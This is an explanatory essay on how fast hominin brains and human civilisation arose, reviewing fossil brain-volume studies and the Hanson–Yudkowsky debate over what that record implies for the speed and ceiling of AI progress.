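# How Fast Human Intelligence and Human Civilisation Arose, and What This Says About AI

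## The timeline and the two inferences drawn from it

Human intelligence appeared late in the history of life, and civilisation appeared late in the history of humans. Animals have had brains for roughly 600 million years. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about seven million years ago. Biologists call every species on the human side of that split a hominin, though older writing on AI often uses "hominid". Farming, cities, science and computers all arose in the last ten thousand years.

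Since the late 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have used this record as evidence about how fast machine intelligence could increase and whether human ability lies near some natural limit. They relied on it heavily because, for most of that period, evolution offered the only known example of general intelligence coming into existence. It is a single example, though, and much of the argument depends on exactly what increased and when.

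### The dates

The fossil and tool dates below come from *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023), which compares 193 fossil skulls with the archaeological record. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), gives the date for *Homo erectus*, an early member of the human genus, and quotes the rough figures that the economist Robin Hanson uses for animal brains, farming and industry.

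| Event | Years ago | Time since the previous event | Times shorter than the interval before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First animal brains | 600 million | | |
| Split from chimpanzees | at least 7.3 million | 593 million | |
| First stone tools | 3.3 million | 4 million | 150 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million | 1.5 million | 2.7 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 1 |
| Farming | 10,000 | 290,000 | 5 |
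| Industry | 200 | 9,800 | 30 |
| Commercial computers | 75 | 125 | 80 |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The table puts the split at 7.3 million years ago because the split must be at least as old as the oldest hominin fossils. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) lists it at 5.1 million, which is too recent for those fossils. *Homo sapiens* could be 200,000 years old instead of 300,000. The oldest known specimen of a species or type of tool is also nearly always younger than its real first appearance. As Weber points out, the species or tool had usually existed for a long time before it became common enough to leave a specimen that someone would find.

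The intervals shrink, but not at every step. *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about as long as the first stone tools to *Homo erectus*. The intervals shrink most at the two ends of the table, and the choice of entries affects how much they seem to shrink. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) listed events from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the personal computer, with gaps that repeatedly halve, and then gave the best argument against taking the list seriously. He wrote that a historian in 1525 could have noted Western printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540. The pattern may only reflect how people remember the past, giving equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of it.

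Pooling many lists does not solve the problem. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) collected 128 milestones from scientists, published sources and ChatGPT, and grouped them into 14, from the control of fire to AI. It treated the 14 as equally important and defined the complexity each one added as its importance divided by the time until the next. By this definition, the added complexity rises whenever the listed milestones get closer together, so the measure cannot be used to confirm that anything besides the list is accelerating.

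Still, this kind of bias has limits. No choice of milestones could make farming start a million years earlier, or make the time from farming to computers much longer than ten thousand years.

### How genes and skills spread

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many of their offspring survive. Selection pressure is the strength of that effect. Selection works one generation at a time and can only favour differences that help now.

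A simple calculation shows how slowly natural selection spreads a useful gene variant. Suppose a new variant gives its carriers a fraction *s* more surviving offspring than average. Its chance of reaching fixation, meaning that every member of the population eventually carries it, is about 2*s*. If it does, the expected time is 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. A variant with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has a 6 per cent chance of fixation and will most likely vanish by chance while few individuals carry it. Yudkowsky calculates that in a population of half a million, such a variant takes 875 generations to reach fixation if it survives. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, more than twice the time since farming began.

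Human brains may still have changed over the last ten thousand years. Selection can act on many variants at once, and a trait can shift noticeably before any one of them reaches fixation. Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after the start of agriculture, though he suspects that much of it concerned things like digesting milk and wheat. But ten thousand years is very little time for complicated new machinery to evolve, because its parts have to arrive more or less in sequence. If one variant helps only in the presence of a second, selection cannot favour the first until the second is common.

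Weber describes culture as a second inheritance system alongside the genes, but it works differently. A person can learn from a parent, a neighbour, a stranger or someone younger. People can also make improvements on purpose and pass them on within days. Transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly, matters a great deal. If that probability is 90 per cent, a chain of teachers and pupils lasts about ten links on average before a copy fails; at 95 per cent it lasts about twenty. Long chains allow cumulative culture, learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what any one individual could invent. Many animals learn from one another, and biologists still argue over whether chimpanzees, crows or macaques have cumulative culture, but they agree that humans accumulate far more.

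### Four things that could have increased

*The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) criticises charts of evolutionary transitions for showing shorter and shorter intervals without identifying what is speeding up. The table of dates above has the same defect, since it begins with an organ, moves on to tools and species, and ends with ways of running an economy. Discussions of AI often shift between four quantities that need separate names.

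| Quantity | What measures it | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | Endocranial volume, the volume inside a skull | How the brain was organised |
| Individual ability | Tests on living humans and apes; for extinct species, guesses from skulls and tools | Nobody can test a *Homo erectus*, and good tools may reflect good teaching |
| Stock of shared knowledge | Artefacts, then written records, then counts of scientific papers | How much each item is worth |
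| Power over the environment | Population, range of habitats, economic output | How much of the power comes from intelligence |

Brain size is the best-documented measure, but it is also the one least closely tied to the abilities people care about. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with measured intelligence among living humans at around 0.3, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation, and childhood nutrition may explain part of that.

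Knowledge is harder to count. Weber concedes that no metric scale exists for comparing an early hand axe with an ivory figurine. Publication counts exist for recent centuries, and *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites a finding that scientific output doubles every nine years. It also cites research showing logarithmic returns. Together, these imply that exponential growth in papers yields only linear growth in results, so even for recent centuries the shape of the curve depends on which of the two is plotted.

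Farming shows how far power over the environment, accumulated knowledge and individual brainpower can diverge. Hanson was tracking power over the environment, and farming matters to him because the human economy began to grow much faster. Yudkowsky was tracking the accumulation of knowledge, and in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) he doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He cared about farming because settled life led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Both accounts treat individual brains as roughly constant.

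The same difficulty affects comparisons with other apes. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but humans are also far more numerous and can talk and write. Yudkowsky notes that the more of the difference we attribute to population and communication, the less is left for better individual brains to explain. He adds that the causes probably depend on one another, since chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing skills might still never learn algebra.

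### The speed inference

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it goes like this:

1. Brains existed for about 600 million years, and hominins for about seven million, before any species had farming, writing or machines.
2. After *Homo sapiens* appeared, all of these followed within about 300,000 years, and most of the change came in the last 10,000.
3. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so the speed-up came from something about intelligence and not from a better process for producing it.
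4. Whatever that something is, it will hold for AI systems as well.
5. Therefore the intelligence of AI systems, or the power it brings, can rise quickly after a long slow approach.

The "or" in the conclusion joins two claims with unequal support. The record leaves no doubt that power rose quickly, but it gives much weaker grounds for a sudden rise in individual ability. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, because several million years leave room for a long series of adaptations. The third premise is also doubtful. Selection's basic mechanism stayed the same, but competition among hominins probably depended increasingly on brains, so the selection pressure on brains may have grown.

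A more modest version of the argument needs no sudden jump. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky sees no sign of that. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. He grants that these are only three points on a continuous record, and that the comparison also requires judging how much ability improved between them. He adds that an AI system could use its gains to design further improvements to itself, which no hominin could do to its own brain. The result might be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965.

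Some recent arguments reach a similar conclusion without relying on the fossil record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the growth of research effort. It estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, and expects a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years once the two totals are comparable. This kind of argument could be right even if the evolutionary one is wrong.

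### The headroom inference

The other inference concerns how far intelligence can go:

1. Selection improved hominin brains in small steps, and the first species able to start a technological civilisation started one soon afterwards, by evolutionary standards.
2. Brains went no further because of constraints such as their energy cost and the width of the birth canal, and because culture then changed the world faster than genes could respond.
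3. Those constraints do not bind minds that run on computers.
4. No known reason exists for better minds to become suddenly harder to build just above the human level.
5. Therefore human ability is not close to a ceiling for other minds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" in an online *Science AMA* session (2014). If intelligence rises gradually, the first species able to start a civilisation should be only just intelligent enough to do so. This reasoning is fairly strong, but it assumes that the limit of useful intelligence is higher than the level needed to start a civilisation, which is the point in dispute.

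The fourth premise rests partly on the absence of evidence. Yudkowsky tries to strengthen it with positive evidence of poor design, noting that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads despite having around a hundred trillion connections between neurons. Someone could reply that humans have crossed a final threshold of generality, beyond which any mind can think anything thinkable if it has enough time. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines such a threshold. Yudkowsky answers that many people try to understand linear algebra and fail, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that humans are fully general.

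Either the speed inference or the headroom inference could be true without the other. AI could far surpass human ability but take many decades to do so, or it could improve very fast and then stall not far above the best humans.

### Who brought the record into the AI debate

Hanson came first, describing world history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) as a few long periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry) and suggesting animal brains as a possible earlier one. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he argued that machine intelligence could start another such period. He called the oldest eras "very speculative" in that article, and admitted in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data before settled farming are poor.

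Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from Hanson's series. All the growth since farming happened while the human brain stayed much the same, so he thought the series could not show what happens once the brain itself can be improved. After he circulated a draft chapter on AI, Hanson objected in a mailing-list reply, *Two draft papers* (2006), that knowledge grows in the largest system able to share it. For humans that system is the whole economy, and Hanson saw no reason why one AI should get far ahead of everyone else. According to the summary page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011.

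Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about method. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measured past transitions, an approach known as taking the outside view. Yudkowsky wanted a causal account of why growth had the shape it did, and complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Bostrom's emphasis was closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side in 2018 with new objections.

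In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson attributed culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view of intelligence.

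## The growth of the hominin brain over three million years

Brain growth is the only kind of growth in the human record that researchers can measure on hundreds of fossils. Brains rot, but each leaves a space of nearly the same size inside the skull. Researchers used to make a cast of that space and measure how much water it displaced. Now they usually scan the skull and compute the volume. Both methods often require reconstructing missing bone, and their results can differ. For a skull from Ngawi in Java, water displacement gave a volume of 870 cm³ and a scan gave 959 cm³.

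The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a review by Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023). Living chimpanzees average 405 cm³.

| Species | When it lived | Mean volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | about 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (also called early African *Homo erectus*) | from just under 2 million | 825 | 4 |
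| *Homo erectus* in Java and China | about 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | at least 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* | late Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Researchers agree that brain volume roughly tripled, but disagree about whether it grew steadily, in bursts or at an accelerating rate, and about whether brains grew within species or mainly when new species appeared. The pattern of growth matters to the argument about AI because Yudkowsky and others have used it to judge whether intelligence became harder to improve as it increased.

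### Bursts, plateaus and acceleration

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) pooled fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls covering 3.2 million years. Gingerich treated the skulls as a single broad lineage rather than sorting them into species, but left out a heavy-jawed side branch and two late species with small brains. He grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, which is about the error in dating a typical fossil, and compared the change in average brain size over each stretch of time with what random change would produce. He called a smaller change than that stasis and a larger one directional change.

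Gingerich's analysis gave four phases. Brain size was roughly static from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, was static again until about 700,000, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries are imprecise, and the last phase of growth could have begun at any time between 1.1 million and 400,000 years ago. Whether a phase is classed as static or growing also depends on the width of the time bins. With bins of 50,000 years, Gingerich could no longer tell the two phases of growth from random change. With bins of 200,000 years, the growth was clear but the plateaus looked random. The turning points near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago were more consistent, appearing in most versions of the analysis.

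In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) used living primates to predict how large a brain each hominin should have had for its body weight and its place in the family tree. The average brain of *Australopithecus africanus* exceeded the prediction by 57 per cent, that of *Homo erectus* by 121 per cent and that of *Homo sapiens* by 238 per cent. They then fitted four models to these excesses and compared them using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Accelerating growth in one direction scored −23.4, acceleration with no preferred direction −21.9, steady growth −17.6 and random change −14.6. The first two scores are too close to separate with confidence, but both models with acceleration scored clearly better than the two without it. These results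 rest on about ten species averages.

Neither analysis could establish whether brains grew within species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues designed a study to test this, *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). For each of 285 skulls, they separated the average age of its species from how much older or younger the skull was than that average. Many dates, body weights and species labels are uncertain, so they generated 1,000 versions of the data in which these varied and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees.

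Within species, later skulls had larger brains relative to body weight. Between species, the researchers found no separate trend with time, although heavier species had larger brains. The increase within species was faster in those that lived more recently, with a correlation of 0.74, and was fastest in Neanderthals. The number of branching points in the lineage leading to a species did not predict its brain size, which counts against the idea that brains grew in bursts as new species formed. Body weight is the weakest part of the data, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no estimate and the researchers drew one at random from the range for the species. They got the same pattern when they filled the gaps by another method.

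Tattersall and colleagues, using much the same fossils, argue instead that most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of a new species. East African skulls show no upward trend between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, and then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears with a much larger brain.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about where one species ends and another begins. In Java, the average brain volume of the fossil skulls is 917 cm³ at Sangiran, one of the oldest sites, 986 cm³ at the later site of Sambungmacan, and 1,148 cm³ at Ngandong, which is much younger. If all these skulls belong to *Homo erectus*, brains grew by a quarter within one species. But Tattersall and colleagues suspect that the Ngandong people were a separate species, in which case much of that growth counts as a difference between species. Püschel and colleagues let doubtful skulls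 switch species in their analysis, but only between species that researchers had already proposed for them. Tattersall and colleagues think the fossils contain more species than anyone has yet recognised, and dividing them further would attribute more of the growth to differences between species.

Average hominin brain size could have risen even if each species stayed almost unchanged, as long as species with larger brains survived more often. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) describes this extreme case and credits the idea to the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge.

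The findings conflict partly because Miller and colleagues used a single average for *Homo erectus*, a species that lasted more than a million years, so their method could not have detected the 800,000-year plateau that Gingerich found. Gingerich did not correct for body size. In the data that Miller and colleagues used, females weighed about 30 kg in *Australopithecus afarensis* and 57 kg in *Homo erectus*, so larger bodies may account for part of the first phase of brain growth he found. They probably do not account for all of it, because *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) also reports a steep upturn, starting about 2.5 million years ago, after correcting for body size.

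The result least favourable to gradual directional selection comes from Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*. They measured the shape and size of 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones, arranged them in two sequences of groups, one leading to modern humans and the other to Neanderthals, and tested six models of change. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to modern humans, random change received 96 per cent of the statistical support and gradual directional selection less than 4 per cent. For overall size, stasis received 84 per cent.

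Hubbe and Harvati's finding of stasis is odd, because the skulls plainly got bigger. But their sequence leading to modern humans has only six groups, and their definition of stasis allows the groups to scatter around a fixed average. Their scoring also penalises complicated models, and before that penalty, directional selection fitted the main changes in shape better than the other models did. They accept that they had too few groups to test properly for bursts of growth, and when they removed the earliest group from the Neanderthal sequence, models with rapid shifts scored best. Their result is decent evidence that the skulls can be explained without steady selection for bigger brains, but much weaker evidence that selection played no part.

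Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, tested more directly whether chance could explain the growth. They calculated how much brain size would change through genetic drift, the random changes that occur because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. For an assumed effective population of 5,000 over 74,000 generations, the observed growth was 3.4 standard deviations beyond what drift alone should produce. A second model, which allows for a continuing supply of new mutations, gave 2.1 standard deviations. Selection was therefore probably involved, although under the second model there is about a 2 per cent chance of growth this large without it.

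### Blood flow

The brain may have changed more than its growth in volume suggests. *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster* (Seymour, Bosiocic and Snelling, 2016) estimated how much blood the brains of extinct hominins received. Two arteries, the internal carotids, supply nearly all the blood to the cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking. Each passes snugly through a hole in the base of the skull, and arteries widen or narrow over time to suit the flow they carry. The researchers measured the holes and used them to calculate the width of the arteries, and from that the flow. They estimated that flow rose sixfold while volume rose three and a half times, so each cubic centimetre of brain received about 1.7 times as much blood.

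The following year Seymour, Bosiocic and Snelling (2017) published a correction. Three of the skulls were commercial casts, and the maker had modelled some details for teaching instead of copying them from the fossil. One of the originals had no skull base. Removing the three casts hardly changed the estimate of 1.7, but the estimate is imprecise. On the corrected figures, flow increases with volume to the power of 1.45 ± 0.42. At the lower end of that range the flow per cubic centimetre barely rises, and at the upper end it nearly triples. The calculation also depends on the cube of the artery's radius, so a 10 per cent error in the radius becomes an error of about a third in the flow.

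If the estimate is right, later hominins had more brain tissue and used more energy per unit of it. Seymour and colleagues attribute the extra energy use to more numerous or more active connections between neurons, but researchers cannot confirm this from the size of a hole in a skull.

### How slow the growth was, and what the slowness means

Suppose that average brain volume grew at a constant percentage rate from 450 to 1,350 cm³ in three million years. At 25 years per generation, that is 120,000 generations. Tripling over that many generations requires growth of about 0.0009 per cent per generation (ln 3 / 120,000). The average brain would have grown by about 0.004 cm³ per generation at the beginning and 0.012 cm³ at the end.

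Biologists usually express such rates in standard deviations, because selection acts on the differences between individuals. They usually assume that one standard deviation of brain size is about 10 per cent of the average. Gingerich checked this against two sets of weighed human brains, one of 906 and the other of 1,656, and got 10 and 9 per cent. At 10 per cent, the entire tripling comes to 11 standard deviations, and the rate in the example is 0.00009 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich's long-term estimate from the fossils is almost the same, at about 0.0001.

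He also estimated how much brain size changed from one generation to the next. No fossil site preserves successive generations of a population, so he calculated the rate of change between pairs of dated samples, plotted 4,747 of these rates against the time between the samples, and extended the trend back to a single generation. This gave a change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, the same as the median of 814 such rates that biologists have measured in living populations.

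A rate of 0.15 standard deviations per generation is about 1,600 times the long-term rate in the example. If brains had grown that much every generation, they would have tripled in 73 generations, or less than two thousand years. But the rate counts decreases as well as increases, including what Roseman and Auerbach call "a good deal of jittering back and forth", so net growth was much slower.

The figure of 0.15 is probably also too high because many of Gingerich's samples contain only one or two individuals, since his 233 skulls are spread over 98 dates. Two people from the same population typically differ by about one standard deviation, so some of the apparent change between samples must be ordinary variation between individuals. When he averaged the skulls within bins of 100,000 years, the estimate fell to 0.009, and with further smoothing to 0.003.

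The argument does not depend on that estimate. Roseman and Auerbach start from the amount of heritable variation in brain size and ask how strong selection must have been. They measure strength as the percentage gain in surviving offspring that comes with a 1 per cent increase in a trait. In studies of wild populations, selection on body size and shape averages around 0.3. Steady selection of that strength would triple brain size in about 400 generations, or 10,000 years, if the supply of heritable variation held out and larger brains had no offsetting costs. Neither condition is realistic, but the 10,000-year figure would have to be hundreds of times too low for three million years to be the fastest possible pace.

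Very weak selection is enough to explain the actual growth. Roseman and Auerbach's published figure is 0.01 over long intervals, which means that someone with a brain 10 per cent larger than average needed to leave only 0.1 per cent more surviving offspring, averaged over the whole period. Their formula gives only about 0.001 for the growth in the example above, which lowers the advantage to about 0.01 per cent.

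The plateaus explain little of why brain growth was so slow. Gingerich's two phases of growth lasted about 1.2 million years in total, so even if all the growth took place in them, it was only two and a half times faster than the overall average. A more likely explanation is that the drawbacks of larger brains, which needed more food and made births more difficult, were nearly always almost as great as the benefits, and that the balance between the two kept shifting.

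The three million years therefore reflect how often larger brains were an advantage, and how great the advantage was, so they are a poor measure of how hard it was to build a better brain. Arguing that AI must improve slowly because evolution took so long confuses time with difficulty. The same mistake can support the claim that AI will improve quickly. Yudkowsky's comparison of the intervals between fossil species, for example, treats elapsed time as a rough measure of evolutionary effort.

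### Did better brains make more brain worth having?

Yudkowsky used reasoning from economics to draw a further conclusion from the fact that brains grew at all. A body can use energy for its brain, its immune system or anything else. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour individuals who shifted energy to the immune system, until the last unit used in each brought the same benefit. In a species near this balance, brain size indicates how much a slightly larger brain would help survival and reproduction.

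Suppose a mutation lets the human brain, which uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, do the same work with 19 per cent. The brain could then shrink and free the saved energy, or it could stay large and do more. Yudkowsky compares this with lighting a house. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on light after switching to more efficient bulbs. But if more light is still worth having, the total bill may rise because each unit of electricity now produces more light, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox.

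Hominin brains grew over three million years. Yudkowsky concludes from this that extra thinking continued to bring substantial benefits, that extra neurons continued to produce substantial extra thinking, and that improvements in the brain's methods made additional tissue more valuable. If hominins clever enough to outwit a deer had gained little from further cleverness, or if extra neurons had added very little thinking, better mental methods would have led to smaller brains.

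Humans have brains three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but their methods of thinking also improved, so Yudkowsky cautions that the comparison does not show what extra brain tissue would achieve by itself. He argues that it does rule out the pessimistic view that each modest gain in intelligence requires a many-fold increase in hardware, because brain size did not increase a hundredfold from *Australopithecus* to modern humans. He takes this to support models in which an AI system can make large gains by acquiring computers that already exist.

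The argument has a gap, however, because brains could also have grown as food energy became more plentiful. If hominins began to eat better, each unit of energy would have mattered less, and a larger brain could have been a net benefit even though each additional neuron added less than the one before. Hubbe and Harvati similarly propose that meat and cooking lifted limits on brain size. In terms of Yudkowsky's analogy, a household's lighting bill can rise because the household got richer.

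The brain's share of the energy budget helps somewhat to decide between these explanations. Seymour and colleagues cite figures of 20 to 25 per cent of resting energy use for humans and 8 to 10 per cent for other primates. If richer food had been the only cause, all the organs might have expanded and the brain's share need not have changed much. That it more than doubled suggests that larger brains came to bring more benefit for the energy they used, compared with other organs. But the reason might lie outside the brain, since the same amount of thinking could have brought more offspring once hominins lived in groups where rivals could plan, form alliances and deceive. Yudkowsky distinguishes how much thinking a larger brain produces from how many offspring that thinking produces, and only the first relationship would carry over to an AI system.

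The human brain may have shrunk after an improvement in how it worked. Average volume in *Homo sapiens* fell from 1,499 cm³ in the late Ice Age to 1,330 cm³ today. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the fall to symbolic thought, which they believe gave better results with less tissue. This is speculation, because they have no direct evidence of how anyone's brain processed information. If they are right, the fall is what Yudkowsky's argument associates with diminishing returns. He himself allows that returns may have levelled off recently without people becoming any less intelligent.

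### Did selection get less for its effort as brains improved?

Yudkowsky also argues that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better, so a given amount of selection did not produce much less improvement. As evidence, he cites the intervals between fossil species and a chart of brain size against time, which he says looks straight or curves moderately upwards. Growth at a constant percentage rate also curves upwards when plotted in cubic centimetres, so an upward curve does not by itself show that the percentage rate increased. A brain that tripled from 450 to 1,350 cm³ at an even rate over three million years would gain 199 cm³ in the first million, 287 in the second and 414 in the third. But Püschel and colleagues used logarithms, which remove this effect, and still found that growth sped up.

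He also suggests that if returns had fallen steeply, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up. Chimpanzees should then have acquired a simple form of language by the time hominins had developed full grammar. Poison follows this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none has poison so much better that it has displaced all the others.

Other hominins are a better comparison for humans than chimpanzees, which may never have faced the same selection. They were the closest competitors, and several had brains that grew at a similar pace. Tattersall and colleagues describe brains growing independently in at least three lineages, in Africa, Europe and eastern Asia. Neanderthals had brains almost as large as those of *Homo sapiens* until they died out about 40,000 years ago. The present gap between humans and other animals exists partly because their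 nearest rivals are extinct, so it is weak evidence of how quickly human intelligence evolved.

Stronger selection poses a more serious problem. Brain growth depends on how strongly selection favoured better brains and on how much improvement each unit of selection produced, but fossils show only the combined result. If selection became ten times stronger while growth stayed the same, each unit of selection must have produced a tenth as much improvement. Yudkowsky thinks selection on brains almost certainly increased, and he considers the possibility that it rose a thousandfold after *Homo erectus*.

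In his reply, he returns to the formulas for the spread of a gene variant. A variant with advantage *s* has a chance of fixation of about 2*s*, and fixation takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of size *N*. The table extends the earlier example, a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, to smaller advantages. Population size has little effect on the time. With 5,000 individuals, the 875 generations in the first row would become 568.

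| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of fixation | Generations to fixation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

If the benefit of each new variant had fallen a hundredfold, from 3 to 0.03 per cent, evolution would have become very slow, because nearly all of these variants would have disappeared by chance and a successful one would have taken most of the period covered by the fossils to spread. Yudkowsky argues that the benefit cannot have fallen very far, since brains continued to change. Stronger selection would then have produced a great deal of improvement, leaving humans much further ahead of chimpanzees than the time since their lineages split suggests.

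This sets a minimum for the number of extra offspring, but not necessarily for the gain in intelligence. Under sexual selection, if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, someone very slightly cleverer than the competition may have many more children. A tiny mental improvement would then spread quickly, and improvements could keep shrinking without any slowdown in the fossil record. Competition for status or allies could have the same effect. Yudkowsky accepts that, to whatever extent this happened, the evolutionary evidence exaggerates how much similar improvements would help an AI system. An AI working on protein folding gets no extra reward for being slightly better than another AI. He thinks the effect would have to be implausibly large to overturn his conclusion, but he does not estimate its size.

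The floor is also less certain for a trait like brain size than for a single mutation, because brain size can shift through many variants at once without any reaching fixation. By Roseman and Auerbach's figures, selection could also have intensified without being detected. The net strength required was between 0.001 and 0.01, and even a tenfold increase would leave it well below the 0.3 typical of wild populations. The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found is consistent with constant returns and rising selection, or with falling returns if selection rose faster than returns fell.

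Stasis is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument about cumulative selection than for his argument about energy. The energy argument is compatible with a plateau of 800,000 years, since brain size should stay constant while the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain are in balance. What ended the balance is unknown, and Gingerich found no simple explanation for any of his turning points in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour. The cumulative selection argument uses elapsed time as a rough measure of how much selection favoured better brains. But there may have been hardly any net selection for them during a plateau, so two equal periods could contain very different amounts. The absence of a slowdown is therefore modest evidence against steeply falling returns, and it would be stronger evidence if someone could estimate selection on hominin brains separately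 from the growth it produced.

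## Why brains stopped growing

Some hominin brains never grew much, and the brains of *Homo sapiens* stopped growing long ago. The headroom inference assumes that features of the human body stopped this growth.

Brains stop evolving to be larger once the drawbacks of extra size match the benefits. A larger brain might need too much food or make birth too dangerous. Greater intelligence might stop leading to more surviving children. Or extra brain tissue might stop adding much intelligence. Only this last limit might also apply to other kinds of mind.

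### Species with small brains, and Neanderthals

*Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago. Its one measured skull held about 430 cm³, barely more than a chimpanzee's. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) credits the species with sophisticated tools and perhaps the ability to navigate. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa around 300,000 years ago, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³. Its discoverers claim that it buried its dead, but other researchers dispute this, so the species is weaker evidence of what a small brain can do.

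Tattersall and colleagues think that both lineages probably kept the small brains of their early ancestors. *Homo floresiensis* may instead have descended from the larger-brained *Homo erectus* and shrunk on an island with little food. In either case, a hominin with a third of the modern human brain volume survived until quite recently, so the advantage of a larger brain must have depended on where and how a species lived.

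Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of *Homo sapiens* at the time. Ten late Neanderthals in Tattersall and colleagues' list averaged 1,567 cm³, compared with 1,499 cm³ for *Homo sapiens* of the late Ice Age. But Neanderthals are a poor example of brains that stopped growing, because later ones tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, and brain size may still have been increasing when the species died out.

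The largest Ice Age *Homo sapiens* skull in the same list held 1,775 cm³, a third more than today's average. Its owner survived birth, found enough food and grew up. A human body could therefore survive with a brain well above the average size, so something else stopped the average from rising.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled brain volumes from 985 skulls of apes and hominins from the last ten million years. They fitted a line to the volumes and used a computer to find the dates when its slope changed. Growth sped up 2.1 million years ago and slowed 1.5 million years ago. About 3,000 years ago, brains began to shrink, some 50 times as fast as they had grown at their fastest. At the fitted rate, they would have lost about 11 per cent of their volume since then.

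The skulls are very unevenly spread over time. *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (Villmoare and Grabowski, 2022) points out that only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. The most recent century contained 578 skulls, more than half the total. Of those, 165 belonged to Australian hunter-gatherers, who did not live in the kind of complex societies that DeSilva and colleagues had linked to the shrinkage.

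Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls within each century so that the large recent samples would not dominate. They then looked for a change of slope over the last 300,000 years and again over the last 30,000. They found none near 3,000 years ago and concluded that human brain size had been "remarkably stable" throughout. The original analysis had not reported a significance test for the recent change of slope. When Villmoare and Grabowski ran one on the full set of skulls, the change was not significant.

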